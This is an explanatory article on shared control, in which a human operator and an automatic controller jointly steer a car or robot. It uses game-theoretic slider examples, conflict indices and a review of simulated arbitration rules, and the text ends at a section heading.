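# Agreeing and conflicting objectives between a human operator and an automated controller

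## Sharing control, and what it means for two objectives to agree

A car with lane-keeping assistance has two controllers on one steering wheel. The driver turns the wheel by hand, and an electric motor on the steering column also turns it, using a camera's estimate of where the lane runs. The wheel moves according to the sum of these two torques (turning forces) and the torque transmitted back from the tyres. Usually the driver and motor push the same way, and the driver hardly notices the motor. But suppose the driver likes to keep twenty centimetres left of the lane centre, to stay clear of parked cars, while the motor steers for the exact centre. They then push against each other even on a straight, empty road, and the car travels somewhere between their two target paths, although the driver has made no mistake and nothing has broken.

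In shared control, a person (the operator) and an automatic controller or robot (the machine) both influence one system during the same task. It is used in cars, surgical robots, powered wheelchairs, drones and remote manipulators. How well it works depends on whether the two objectives agree, which party is right when they disagree, and how much authority each party has, meaning how strongly its input determines what the system does. These factors are separate, so a machine can have exactly the driver's objective and still be wrong about where the road goes.

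### Shared control and its neighbours

Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term "shared control" to space robotics work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers built systems that took in an operator's commands, inferred the task and adjusted the robot's motion to fit. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, two engineers who worked on undersea robots, distinguished shared control, in which person and computer are active at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. Many later authors start from this distinction. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* credits Sheridan and Verplank with the first definition of shared control and adds that the field still has no standard one.

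Adaptive cruise control is an example of trading control. It holds a set distance to the car ahead until the driver brakes, and then the driver alone controls the pedals. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) excludes such systems from its definition of shared control, which requires operator and machine to be "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. The definition also excludes a lane-departure beep, which never moves the car, and stability control that acts faster than a human hand can. The requirement that either could do the task alone matters for objectives because a machine able to hold the lane by itself must already contain a target line and a rule for returning to it, and the driver can disagree with either.

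Haptic shared control is the steering-wheel case. Both parties apply force to the same wheel, stick or handle, and each senses the other's force.

"Shared autonomy" entered robotics about twenty years after "shared control", with the German ROTEX robot experiment in space in the early 1990s. Hagenow and colleagues use the two names interchangeably, as early authors did, but there is a useful distinction. In shared autonomy, the machine is not given the operator's goal, so it infers the goal and then helps to reach it. An assistive robot arm, for instance, might estimate from the first movement of a joystick which of three cups its user wants. Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur coined "collaborative control" in 1999, initially for remotely driven vehicles. It relies more on dialogue than on joint steering. Their robot sends the operator questions, such as which way to go round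 an obstacle, and continues with its own plan if no answer comes.

Research on shared control grew quickly. Abbink and colleagues found 348 publications containing the term "shared control" in the IEEE's library for 1966 to 1999, and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016.

### Turning two inputs into one

Some rule has to combine what the operator does with what the machine does. Engineers call it arbitration, and the simplest version is blending:

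u = (1 − λ)u_H + λu_A

Here u_H is the operator's input, u_A is the machine's input, u is the command that reaches the vehicle or robot, and λ is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. If the operator steers four degrees left, the machine steers two degrees right, and λ is 0.5, the wheels turn one degree left. This compromise is reasonable on an open road, but it could steer the vehicle into a tree if the operator and the machine are trying to pass the tree on opposite sides.

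Traded control avoids the average by switching λ between 0 and 1. In the remaining option, one party leads and the follower replaces its own target with the leader's. In *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning*, Schneider, Varga and Hohmann (2025) reviewed six published designs and found none in which the operator and machine settle on a path as equals. Where both could influence the path, either one party led or the machine controlled the compromise.

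A haptic steering wheel needs no λ in its software, because the column adds the two torques physically. The machine's authority then depends on how strong the motor is and how stiffly it holds its target wheel angle. A driver can feel a stiff motor, resist it and, if strong enough, overrule it. When the blending is done in software, the computer mixes the driver's steering angle with its own before anything reaches the tyres, so the driver may never feel the machine's contribution. Abbink and colleagues argue that the machine therefore has final authority over steering. Two systems with the same pair of objectives and the same nominal fifty-fifty split can thus give the operator quite different chances of prevailing.

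### What an objective consists of

Control engineers write an objective as a cost that a party tries to keep small. For the lane-keeping car a minimal version, summed over the drive, is

J = Σ [ q(y − r)² + ρT² ]

where y is the car's position across the lane, r the target position, T the torque, q the weight on being off target, and ρ the price of effort. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, give each party a cost of this kind with many variables at once, so that q becomes a table of weights on errors in position, speed and so on.

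"The same objective" is ambiguous. Driver and motor may have the same target r while each counts only its own torque as effort. They then agree about where the car should be, but each does better when the other does the turning. Their objectives are identical only if both minimise the same total, including each other's effort. Even then, they can settle into a poor pair of habits that neither can improve by changing only its own. Game theorists call any pair with this property a Nash equilibrium, whether it is poor or not.

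An engineer can read the machine's cost function from its software, if someone wrote one down, but the operator's J is an estimate, whether researchers instruct people to adopt an objective or fit a cost function to their behavior.

### Ways to disagree

Much of the literature assumes that the human and the controller share an objective. Hagenow and colleagues define the field by people and robots working towards "common goals", and Schneider and colleagues point out that studies commonly assume a single trajectory known to both parties, which in driving is usually the centre of the lane. Schneider and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in general, and it can fail in several ways.

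The most basic disagreement is about the destination. If the driver wants to turn left at a junction and the machine's route goes right, no blend of the two will work.

More often the operator and the controller agree on the destination and differ over the path. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, recorded sixteen people driving a simulator unaided and found that before a bend they placed the car an average of 0.1 metres towards the outside of the bend. An older controller in the same study used the lane centre as its reference path, the line it tries to make the car follow. The difference is small, but a motor that corrects it will do so at every bend.

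Two parties can also weight shared goals differently. In the simulation by Varga and colleagues, the operator's cost function gives position error a weight of 20 and speed error a weight of 12, while the machine's gives them weights of 30 and 3. If both have the same target position, the machine will tend to move there faster because its cost function penalizes speed only lightly.

Two parties can agree on everything except how to divide the effort. Suppose a person and a robot carry a table to an agreed corner by an agreed route. If each tries to minimize only its own effort, each is better off when the other takes more of the weight.

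A human and a controller can also agree on the outcome but differ on timing. A driver approaching a queue of traffic may brake early and gently, while the cruise control brakes late and hard. Both would stop the car the same distance behind the one ahead, but many drivers will press the brake before the cruise control has finished stopping.

Two objectives can conflict for only part of a task. In the opening example, the driver's and motor's objectives conflict only while the car is between their two target lines. If the car drifts half a metre to the right of both lines, steering left lowers both the driver's cost and the motor's.

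### Opposed actions without opposed objectives

In an apparent conflict, the driver and the motor work against each other although they have the same objective. Suppose a driver and a lane-keeping system both aim for the middle of the lane. They can still conflict because of a faulty reading, a wrong belief or a delay. At roadworks, the camera may pick up the old painted line instead of the temporary one, so the motor steers towards the old lane. At night, the driver may believe the road runs straight on when the system's map correctly shows a bend. Or the motor's correction may arrive a few tenths of a second late, after the driver has already brought the car back, and push it off again. Changing either party's objective would not help in these cases, but better sensing, better information or faster hardware would.

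*A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* sorts conflicts by five possible sources: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action implementation. Only intent is clearly a matter of objectives. The human and machine can share an objective and still conflict because of problems in gathering or processing information, or in carrying out an action. Decision-making is harder to classify, since the two may choose differently because they weigh things differently or because one has reasoned badly.

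In the same framework, conflict degrades performance when the operator is right but is desirable when the machine is right, because the machine's push on the wheel warns the driver or overrules a mistake. Abbink and colleagues recommend minimising conflict by modelling the machine's actions on human behaviour. That is good advice for the parked-cars case, but a machine that copied its driver faithfully enough would offer no resistance as the driver drifted off the road.

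In an apparent conflict, who is right depends on the facts, such as whether the road bends. When the objectives truly differ, there may be no fact that decides who is right, because neither the driver who keeps twenty centimetres left nor the engineer who chose the lane centre is mistaken about anything.

### Who keeps the score

This makes the phrase "task performance" ambiguous. Suppose a driver alone would keep twenty centimetres left of centre, and with the motor switched on the car settles at ten. Measured from the lane centre, the error has halved, and an experimenter could report that assistance improved lane keeping by 50 per cent, but measured from the driver's own line, the error has grown from zero to ten centimetres. Both figures are correct, so when objectives differ, a result means little unless the reader knows whose objective the experimenter used to score it.

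Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 and found that the most common measure was the NASA task load index, a questionnaire on which operators rate their own workload. Tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time were also common. Driving studies often add acceptance ratings and some measure of safety, such as distance from the edge of the lane. Samples tend to be small, with a median of ten participants among studies that had more than two.

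These measures differ in whose objective they reflect. Tracking error is measured against a reference path, and if the experimenter uses the machine's path, a machine with more authority will tend to score better almost by definition. Success and completion time presuppose a goal and a wish for speed, which the operator may not have. Effort, when it means the force the operator applies, covers only part of the operator's objective. Workload and acceptance reflect the operator's experience, but an operator can be pleased with a system that is steering somewhere unwise. Safety is the closest to neutral, since neither party's objective normally includes a crash. But setting a safety margin still involves a choice, because moving away from parked cars brings the vehicle closer to oncoming traffic.

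The choice of test conditions can also bias the score. Abbink and colleagues concede that researchers, themselves included, have usually tested shared control within the range of situations they designed the machine for, an approach they call "rather self-confirming". Within that range the machine is nearly always right, so following it looks like good performance. Researchers need to test beyond the machine's limits to see what happens when the operator should override it.

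### Measuring conflict

Since nobody can observe the operator's objective directly, researchers look for conflict in the forces. One common measure is the share of time in which the operator's torque and the machine's have opposite signs, one turning left and the other right. Scholtens and colleagues used it to compare two haptic controllers. Another is the integral of the product of the two torques,

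CI = ∫ T_H T_A dt,

which Nguyen, Rath and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness*, call an index of cooperativeness. It rises while the parties push the same way and falls while they push against each other, and hard pushes count for more than soft ones. Some controllers use an index of this sort to decide how much authority the machine should have.

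The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose that, over ten seconds of driving, the driver and the motor oppose each other with 0.5 newton-metres each for nine seconds, then pull together with 2 newton-metres each for one second on a sharp bend. By the first measure, they were in conflict 90 per cent of the time. The second measure, the integral of the product of their torques, is −2.25 for the first nine seconds and +4 for the last, and the total of +1.75 counts as cooperation.

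Neither measure detects objectives directly, and errors occur in both directions. When the car has drifted to the right of both target lines, driver and motor both steer left and each measure records agreement, although their objectives differ. A late motor or a misread lane marking can just as easily produce opposed torques when driver and motor have the same objective. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, noting that their index can fall while objectives are the same because of sensor drift, noise or the transition from one state to another. They therefore call a situation non-cooperative only when the index drops below a threshold, which they set by experiment. The threshold filters out some false alarms but doesn't help when driver and motor push the same way for different reasons.

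The comparison by Scholtens and colleagues shows that conflict can fall for reasons other than closer agreement between objectives. Their old controller followed the lane centre, while the new one followed a path fitted to the average of what the sixteen drivers had done unaided. With the new controller, opposed torques were 2.3 times rarer, and the drivers' own torque fell by a factor of 3.2. The new controller also supplied a steady helping torque through the bend, whether or not the car had strayed from the path, and the researchers attributed the improvement mainly to the combination of that torque and the new path. The drop in conflict alone therefore cannot show how much each contributed. The drivers' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two controllers.

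The first phase of that experiment, in which people drove without assistance, is the better guide to what they were trying to do, because the machine could not yet push them off their path. The recorded path still reflects limited skill as well as preference, since cutting a corner by accident leaves the same trace as cutting it on purpose.

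## What game theory predicts when two controllers act on one system

How hard a driver should turn the wheel depends on what the lane-keeping motor is about to do. If the motor's software responds to the driver, the motor's best torque also depends on the driver's. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other. Given a mathematical statement of each party's objective, a theorist can find the pairs of actions in which neither party could do better by changing only its own action. The theorist can then calculate what happens as the machine's objective moves away from the operator's.

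### The linear-quadratic game

Engineers usually model shared control as a linear-quadratic game. "Linear" means that the system responds in proportion to the inputs, and "quadratic" means that costs grow with the square of errors and efforts. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, uses the standard form, in which the system moves according to

ẋ = Ax + B_H u_H + B_A u_A

Here x is a list of errors, for instance in position and speed, and ẋ is its rate of change. A describes how the system moves when nobody acts on it, while B_H and B_A describe how strongly each party's input changes it. Each party i, operator or machine, has a cost

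J_i = ½ ∫ (xᵀQ_i x + u_HᵀR_iH u_H + u_AᵀR_iA u_A) dt

Q_i contains party i's weights on the errors, and R_iH and R_iA are its weights on the operator's effort and the machine's. If the two parties have different reference paths, each party's cost function measures errors from its own path. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) describes this case for driving.

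Solving the game requires an assumption about how the parties respond to each other. In a Nash equilibrium, each party's strategy is the best reply to the other's, so J_H(u_H*, u_A*) ≤ J_H(u_H, u_A*) for every u_H the operator could choose, and likewise for the machine. In a Stackelberg solution, one party, the leader, commits first, choosing u_L to minimise J_L(u_L, b(u_L)), where b(u_L) is the follower's best reply to u_L. In a Pareto solution, neither party's cost can fall without the other's rising. The usual way to find one is to minimise αJ_H + (1 − α)J_A for some weight α between 0 and 1.

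For a task with no fixed end, the Nash strategies take the form u_i = −K_i x, so each party pushes in proportion to the current errors. The gain is K_i = R_ii⁻¹B_iᵀP_i, where P_i holds the future cost to party i of each present error and satisfies

A_cᵀP_i + P_iA_c + Q_i + K_HᵀR_iH K_H + K_AᵀR_iA K_A = 0

with A_c = A − B_H K_H − B_A K_A. Both gains appear in both parties' equations, so an engineer has to solve for operator and machine together.

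### One slider, two pushes

A much smaller game shows most of what matters. Imagine a slider on a spring that moves one unit for every unit of net force. The operator pushes with u_H and the machine with u_A, and the slider settles at

x = u_H + u_A

Each party's cost is

J_i = q_i(x − r_i)² + u_i²

so each pays for distance from its own target and for its own effort. The operator's target is r_H = 1, and both weights q are 1 to begin with.

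Without a machine, the operator's best choice is a push of 0.5. The slider stops halfway, at x = 0.5, and the operator's cost is 0.50, half from error and half from effort. Pushing harder would add more effort than it removed in error.

With a machine, each party's best push is the one where a small change no longer lowers its own cost. That gives u_H = q_H(r_H − x) and u_A = q_A(r_A − x), and adding the two gives the Nash position:

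x = (q_H r_H + q_A r_A) / (1 + q_H + q_A)

Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, solve general two-player quadratic games this way, taking each party's condition for its own action and solving the two conditions together.

If the machine has the same target, r_A = 1, each party pushes with 0.33, the slider reaches 0.67 and the operator's cost falls to 0.22. If the machine's target is −1, the operator pushes with 1, the machine pushes back with 1, and the slider doesn't move. The operator's cost is 2.00, four times what it was without the machine.

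In between, a machine with a different target can still help the operator. At equilibrium the operator's cost is 2(1 − x)², so the machine helps as long as it leaves the slider nearer to 1 than the operator would get it alone. The operator alone would move it to 0.5, so a machine with that target applies no force. When r_A is below 0.5, the machine pushes against the operator and raises the operator's cost.

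When the machine's target, r_A, lies beyond the operator's target of 1, opposed forces no longer reliably indicate harm. The best machine for this operator has r_A = 2, because it pushes the slider all the way to 1 and the operator can let go, at zero cost. With r_A = 3, the slider overshoots to 1.33 and the operator has to push back. Anyone counting opposed forces would record this as conflict, yet the operator's cost is 0.22, the same as with a machine that shares the operator's target. The operator is worse off than alone only once r_A passes 3.5.

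### Leading, following and bargaining

A Stackelberg follower keeps its own target, unlike the follower in some shared-control designs, which adopts the leader's, so leading does not guarantee the outcome the leader wants. When both targets are 1, the leader pushes with only 0.2 because it expects the follower to make up much of the difference. The follower pushes with 0.4, and the slider stops at 0.6. The leader's cost is 0.20 and the follower's is 0.32, so an operator would rather lead.

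When the targets are opposite, the operator would rather follow. The leader anticipates that a hard push will provoke a harder one, so it reduces its own push to 0.6, and the slider ends on the follower's side of the middle. The leader's cost is 1.80 and the follower's is 1.28. Both are lower than the Nash cost of 2.00 because the leader has stopped escalating.

A bargain in which the parties minimise J_H + J_A does better still. With opposite targets, the slider stays at 0, as it does at the Nash equilibrium, but neither party pushes and each has a cost of 1.00. Half the Nash cost came from effort spent cancelling the other party's effort. The operator's cost is still twice what it would be with no machine.

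*Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* (Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues, 2023) reports the same contrast in a simulation of physical human-robot interaction (pHRI) over time. The person's target was 1 metre along a line and the robot's was 0.5 metres. Under the Nash solution, both kept pushing after the arm had come to rest. Under the Pareto solution, both steered the arm toward an agreed target between the two, and their forces dropped to zero when it arrived because nothing in the simulated arm pulled it back.

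However, if the weighted sum gives the operator's cost a weight of only 0.2, that cost is 2.47 on the slider, more than under Nash, and some of it comes from effort spent pushing towards the machine's target. Franceschi and colleagues doubt that people would accept this. They suggest the Pareto controller for tasks where the person leads, and a Nash controller, or one that treats the other party as a disturbance, where the robot should lead. They also tried the controllers with a trained person and a real robot arm, and the person's forces fitted the Pareto model best. But they had taught this person how each controller behaves and had told the robot the person's target, so the test can't show what an ordinary operator would do.

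### Slacking under a shared target

Minimising the summed cost also changes the result when the targets agree. The best joint plan is for each party to push with 0.4, which brings the slider to 0.8 and costs each 0.20. At the Nash equilibrium, the slider reaches only 0.67 and each party's cost is 0.22. Although the parties share a target, each one's cost includes all of its own effort but not the benefit its push brings to the other, so both push too little.

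The better plan is also unstable. If the machine pushes with 0.4, the operator can ease off to 0.3, for a cost of 0.18. The machine's best reply is then 0.35, the operator's best reply to that is 0.325, and further replies bring both back to 0.33. An engineer can program the machine to keep pushing with 0.4 regardless, but can't make the operator do the same.

How much of a loss this is depends on whether the machine's error should count. The sum J_H + J_A counts the slider's distance from the target twice, once for each party. That makes sense for two people carrying a table, who both want it in the corner, but being off target does a motor no harm. If only the operator's cost and the machine's effort count, the best achievable position is 0.67, which is the Nash outcome. The operator would still prefer 0.8, because the machine does more of the work there.

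Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, model shared control as a potential game, a game whose Nash equilibrium can be found by minimising a single cost function instead of two separate ones. For the slider with a shared target, that function is the error, counted once, plus both efforts. Only games with special structure have an exact potential, so their method searches for an approximate one.

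### Whose costs each party counts

*A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) classifies joint behaviour by whose error and whose effort appear in each party's cost function. The table gives the paper's definitions and applies them to the slider in its last two columns.

| Behaviour | What each party tries to keep small | Operator's cost, same target | Operator's cost, opposite targets |
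|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | Its own error and effort | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| Competition | Its own error and effort, minus the partner's | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Collaboration | Both parties' errors and efforts | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Cooperation: assistance | Operator: own error and effort. Machine: the operator's error and effort | 0.00 | Machine has no target of its own |
| Cooperation: education | Operator: own error and effort. Machine: the operator's error and its own effort | 0.22 | Machine has no target of its own |

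In their vocabulary, "cooperation" means unequal roles fixed in advance and "collaboration" means equal ones, whereas game theorists call any game with binding agreements cooperative. A machine is a competitor when its cost function rewards the operator's failure. A machine that pushes toward −1, the opposite of the operator's target, is only co-active if its cost function leaves out the operator's performance.

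When the two parties have opposite targets, the slider rests at 0 under collaboration, co-activity and competition, but each party's squared effort is 0, 1 and 4 units respectively. A researcher would therefore need to record forces, not just positions, to tell the three apart. When the parties have the same target, neither pushes under competition, because reducing a shared error gives no advantage over a rival.

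In assistance, which the paper also calls master-slave, the machine does all the work because nothing in its cost function discourages effort. That suits a lifting aid but not stroke rehabilitation, because patients recover movement only when they actively try to move. Jarrassé and colleagues therefore propose the education scheme for rehabilitation, in which the robot is designed to limit its own effort. But the scheme relies on the patient caring about the target. In their simulation of a teacher and student moving a 1 kilogram mass, the teacher supplied 0.75 times the effort of a hard-working student and 3.59 times the effort of a lazy one, although the teacher's cost function was the same in both runs.

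Calderone and Oishi replace these categories with a dial. They borrow from psychology the idea of social value orientation, an angle θ that sets how much a party cares about the other's cost:

J_i′ = cos θ_i · J_i + sin θ_i · J_j

where j is the other party. At 0 degrees a party is selfish, and at 45 degrees it weighs both costs equally. If only the machine turns its dial to 45 degrees on the slider with opposite targets, the operator's cost falls from 2.00 to 1.13 and the machine's own cost falls too, to 1.81.

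More altruism isn't always better, because it can make the equilibrium actions grow without limit, as Calderone and Oishi prove for some games. The slider with opposite targets is one of these games. When both dials are at 45 degrees, neither party pushes. Beyond that, each party pushes toward the other's target, and it pushes harder the less it cares about its own effort.

### Authority

Raising q_A from 1 to 3 gives the machine more authority. This can represent more weight on its target or less on its effort, since only the ratio of the two matters. With the same target, the slider now reaches 0.8 and the operator's cost falls from 0.22 to 0.08. With the opposite target, the slider moves to −0.4, away from the operator's target, and the operator's cost rises from 2.00 to 3.92. The threshold between helping and harming the operator stays at r_A = 0.5 however strong the machine is, so more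 authority changes only the size of the effect.

A helpful machine can save the operator at most 0.50, because cost cannot fall below zero, while the cost of an opposed machine climbs towards 8 as its authority grows. Suppose an engineer is unsure whether the machine's target will be 1 or −1. At q_A = 1, the machine lowers the operator's average cost only if the targets agree more than 84 per cent of the time. For a stronger machine, with q_A = 3, they must agree more than 89 per cent of the time. These targets are extreme, and milder disagreement would be easier to tolerate.

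These comparisons use the operator's own cost, but the operator may be wrong about which position is safe. If the safe position is −1, the operator acting alone stops 1.5 units from it. A machine with q_A = 1 reduces that distance to 1.0, and one with q_A = 3 reduces it to 0.6. In this case, the push that made the operator's cost nearly eight times higher is the reason to install the machine. The machine can also be wrong. If it mistakenly infers that the operator wants −1, it pushes exactly as hard as a machine built to aim there, and the operator's cost is 2.00 in both cases. Wang and colleagues warn that driver and automation can fail to cooperate when the system misjudges the driver's intent or the traffic situation.

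### When nobody knows the operator's cost

These predictions require both cost functions, but Varga, Inga and Hohmann point out that in real applications an operator's goals are neither available nor exactly predictable. Fitting a cost function to the operator's behaviour doesn't fully solve this, because several can fit the same behaviour. Suppose an observer sees the operator push with 0.33 while the slider rests at 0.67. The operator could have a target of 1 with a weight of 1, a target of 1.33 with a weight of 0.5, or a target of 0.83 with a weight of 2. Alone, an operator with the first cost function would reach 0.50, one with the second 0.44, and one with the third 0.56. A machine that aims for 0.5 would make no difference to the first operator, help the second and hurt the third.

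On the slider, a second observation with the machine set differently would resolve the ambiguity. This is harder in richer systems. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, assume that the observer knows the dynamics and both parties' complete feedback strategies, and work out every set of costs that would make those strategies a Nash equilibrium. There are generally many such sets, and physical constraints on the system can allow more. An observer who leaves those constraints out of the model may mistake their effects for preferences.

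Knowing the costs may not be enough to predict the outcome either. The slider has a single Nash equilibrium, but Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) show in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* that games that unfold over time can have several, even when x is a single number. They also find that when the costs discount the future, both parties' costs can stay finite at an equilibrium even though the system is unstable. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) includes a game with infinitely many equilibria. When a game has more than one equilibrium, the theory narrows down what the two parties might do but doesn't predict which equilibrium they will settle on.

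### When the operator is not fully rational

A Nash equilibrium also requires each party to anticipate the other correctly. Pairs of people have come close to Nash equilibria in some laboratory tasks, but a driver who has just bought a car does not know what its motor will do. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) calls the assumption of a fully rational operator too optimistic and uses level-k reasoning instead. A level-0 operator acts as if the machine were not there. A level-1 machine plays its best reply to that operator, a level-2 operator plays the best reply to that machine, and so on.

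On the slider, a level-0 operator pushes with 0.5 whatever the machine does. If the machine shares the target and responds as well as it can, the operator's cost is 0.31, higher than the Nash cost of 0.22, because the operator does work that the machine would have done. If the machine's target is −1, the operator's cost is 1.81, slightly lower than the Nash cost of 2.00, because the operator doesn't notice the opposition and so doesn't waste extra effort fighting it. Nash predictions may therefore overstate both the benefit of agreement and the harm of conflict for people new to a machine, at least in a game this simple.

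Ascencio Trejo and colleagues have the robot estimate the operator's level during the task. The robot compares how the system actually moved with how it would have moved under each level, giving more weight to recent evidence. It then chooses its next input by considering all the levels, weighted by their estimated probabilities. In simulation, this gave a lower running cost than responding only to the most likely level. But the simulated operators used levels from the same set the robot was choosing among, and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify behaviour outside that set.

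### When the operator's objective moves

The last assumption is that the operator's objective stays the same when the machine is switched on. A change in effort does not necessarily mean that the objective has changed. The slider's operator pushes with 0.5 when working alone and 0.33 beside a helpful machine, with the same cost function in both cases. An observer who knew the target but did not account for the machine would wrongly conclude that the operator now cared half as much about reaching it.

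But the operator's cost function, J_H, might also change, and in some studies the fitted costs do differ once assistance is on. Varga describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because engineers must identify J_H to design the machine's cost function, J_A, around it, but J_H changes with J_A.

The slider example shows where this could lead. Suppose an engineer wants x = 0.8, and the operator and controller both have the target 1. The formula for the Nash position then requires q_H + q_A = 4, so the engineer sets q_A = 3 for an operator with a weight of 1. The operator sees that the slider is well controlled and makes less effort, which lowers the operator's weight to 0.5. The engineer raises q_A to 3.5, and the operator's weight falls again. If this continues, the controller ends up with all the authority, even though each setting the engineer chose was right for the operator's last measured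 weight.

Varga's remedy is to repeat the design continually while the task runs. The software estimates both parties' feedback gains from recent data and finds the cost weights that best explain those gains as a Nash equilibrium. It then picks the machine's weights so that the new equilibrium minimises a third cost function, a global objective that the system's designers set. This objective may differ from the operator's. In Varga's example of a vehicle with a mechanical arm, the arm's position error has a weight of 50 in the operator's cost function and 35 in the designers'.

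In a two-minute simulation, Varga cut the operator's weight on that error from 50 to 0.5 halfway through, to represent fatigue or poor visibility. A machine that redesigned itself every second kept the arm's tracking error about eleven times smaller than a fixed one did. This is good evidence that the method can follow a change in the operator, but it doesn't test the circular problem, because Varga, not the machine, caused the change. Scarce recent data also limit how well any such method can follow a moving objective. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) derives bounds on the error when an observer has only a finite number of recorded runs. Varga also tried the controller with a person at a joystick, who tracked the path more accurately with it than with the fixed version, but left a study large enough for statistical conclusions to future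 work.

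## Simulations with a computed operator

A computed operator is a second controller that stands in for the person. The researcher writes its objective, so they know it exactly and can change it in the middle of a run, as Varga did by cutting an operator's cost weight from 50 to 0.5. They can also simulate an operator falling asleep or steering at an obstacle without hurting anyone. Provan and Sohége (2018) simulated both in *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy* to see which arbitration rule handles them best.

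### Four rules for one steering wheel

The simulated car makes a double lane change, moving into the next lane and back again past obstacles. Two model-predictive controllers steer it, one representing the human and the other the machine. Each controller predicts where the car will go over the next few moments, finds the steering angles that minimize its objective function, applies the first angle, and repeats the process. Both follow the same reference path, but they put different weights on errors in sideways position and in yaw, the direction the car points.

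Leader-follower control takes its name from Stackelberg games, but in this implementation the human controller and the machine simply take turns steering, one second at a time.

Oracle-based switching relies on an oracle, software with perfect information about the reference path and the obstacles. It fits a curve to the car's last five positions and extends the curve a fraction of a second ahead. The human controller keeps the steering if the predicted position is within 0.2 metres of the path or if the oracle predicts no collision. Otherwise, the machine takes over. The formula printed in the paper reverses the inequalities, so it would give the human control just as the car was about to leave the path or hit something, but the results match the paper's description in words.

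The last two rules blend the commands. In human-dominant blending, the machine's share λ equals the predicted tracking error, so it stays near zero while the car is on the path and grows as the car strays. Machine-dominant blending swaps the shares, giving λ to the human controller. If λ is still the tracking error, the human controller gains influence as the car strays. That is odd for a rule that should guard against bad human input, though it matters little while the machine keeps the error small.

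### Sleep, collision, delay and noise

In the first test, the human controller's command is zero throughout, to represent a driver who has fallen asleep. Machine-dominant blending and leader-follower control lose little accuracy, while human-dominant blending and oracle-based switching do very badly. Provan and Sohége suspect that these last two methods let the car get into a bad position before the machine can act. In the blending formula, a zero command also counts as an instruction to hold the wheels straight, not as the absence of a driver, so with λ at 0.5 a four-degree command from the machine turns the wheels by only two degrees.

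In the second test, a slower sampling rate makes the human controller track the path so badly that the car is on course for a collision. The car still avoids the obstacles under all four rules. Machine-dominant blending gives the smoothest and most accurate drive because the human controller has little influence. Leader-follower control keeps the car's position close to the path, but the yaw angle swings back and forth as the controllers swap roles. Human-dominant blending and oracle-based switching cause less of this swinging but follow the path less accurately.

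The third test delays one signal at a time: the oracle's calculation, the human's command, the machine's command, or the final command that reaches the wheels. The first three delays go up to two seconds, and machine-dominant blending performs best under them. But delaying the final command by half a second is catastrophic under every rule, because choosing well between the two commands helps little if the chosen one arrives late.

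The last test adds a burst of noise to the dominant command for one second, three seconds into the run. Under leader-follower control, the burst arrives just as the human controller begins its turn, so it affects the car fully, and the car needs about two seconds to settle. The car deviates much less under oracle-based switching, partly by luck, because the machine had taken over the steering shortly before the burst hit the human's signal. Under human-dominant blending, the car swings wide but recovers smoothly. For machine-dominant blending, Provan and Sohége put the noise into the machine's signal instead, because noise in the human's would have had no effect. Machine-dominant blending still performs best, by a small margin. However, a burst at one fixed moment is a weak basis for ranking the rules. If it had come a second later, it would not have affected the car under leader-follower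 control, because the human controller would not have been steering.

### Why blending is smooth and switching tracks well

Suppose the machine correctly commands four degrees of left steering while the human controller commands none. An equal blend holds the wheels at two degrees, so the car gets half the correction it needs. Turn-taking gives it the full four degrees for one second and none for the next. The machine can bring the car back to the path during its turn, but the wheels jump by four degrees at every handover, and each controller starts by correcting what the other has just done. This could explain why leader-follower control had a large deviation in the noise test but still tracked accurately overall.

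Blending weakens a bad command by the same arithmetic, which is an advantage when nobody knows which controller is right.

### What the comparison leaves out

According to its abstract, the paper compares identical and conflicting objectives. In every condition it reports, however, the two controllers are meant to follow the same path and differ only in their error weights, so their objectives are never identical. The quality of the commands, especially the human's, changes from test to test. The collision course is therefore only an apparent conflict, because the human controller has the right path but follows it poorly.

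The difference in weights is also unclear, because the paper's explanation doesn't match its numbers. The paper gives the weights on yaw and position, in that order, as 1 and 1 for the human controller and 1 and 0.1 for the machine, then says that the human controller focuses more on yaw. With those numbers, the human controller weights both errors equally and the machine concentrates on yaw. The explanation would fit if position came first, as it does where the paper defines the car's outputs, so this may be a simple slip.

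The order matters because the score counts only position, by adding up the car's sideways distances from the reference path. If position does come first, the machine's cost function is almost entirely about what the score measures. Whichever order is right, the score favours a machine that knows the path. Provan and Sohége conclude that steering is best when the machine has primary control, provided the machine is accurate. They delay the machine's signal and add noise to it, but they never give the machine a wrong path, such as one that follows old lane markings at roadworks. A wrong path could easily reverse the ranking.

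### Two swerves around one pedestrian

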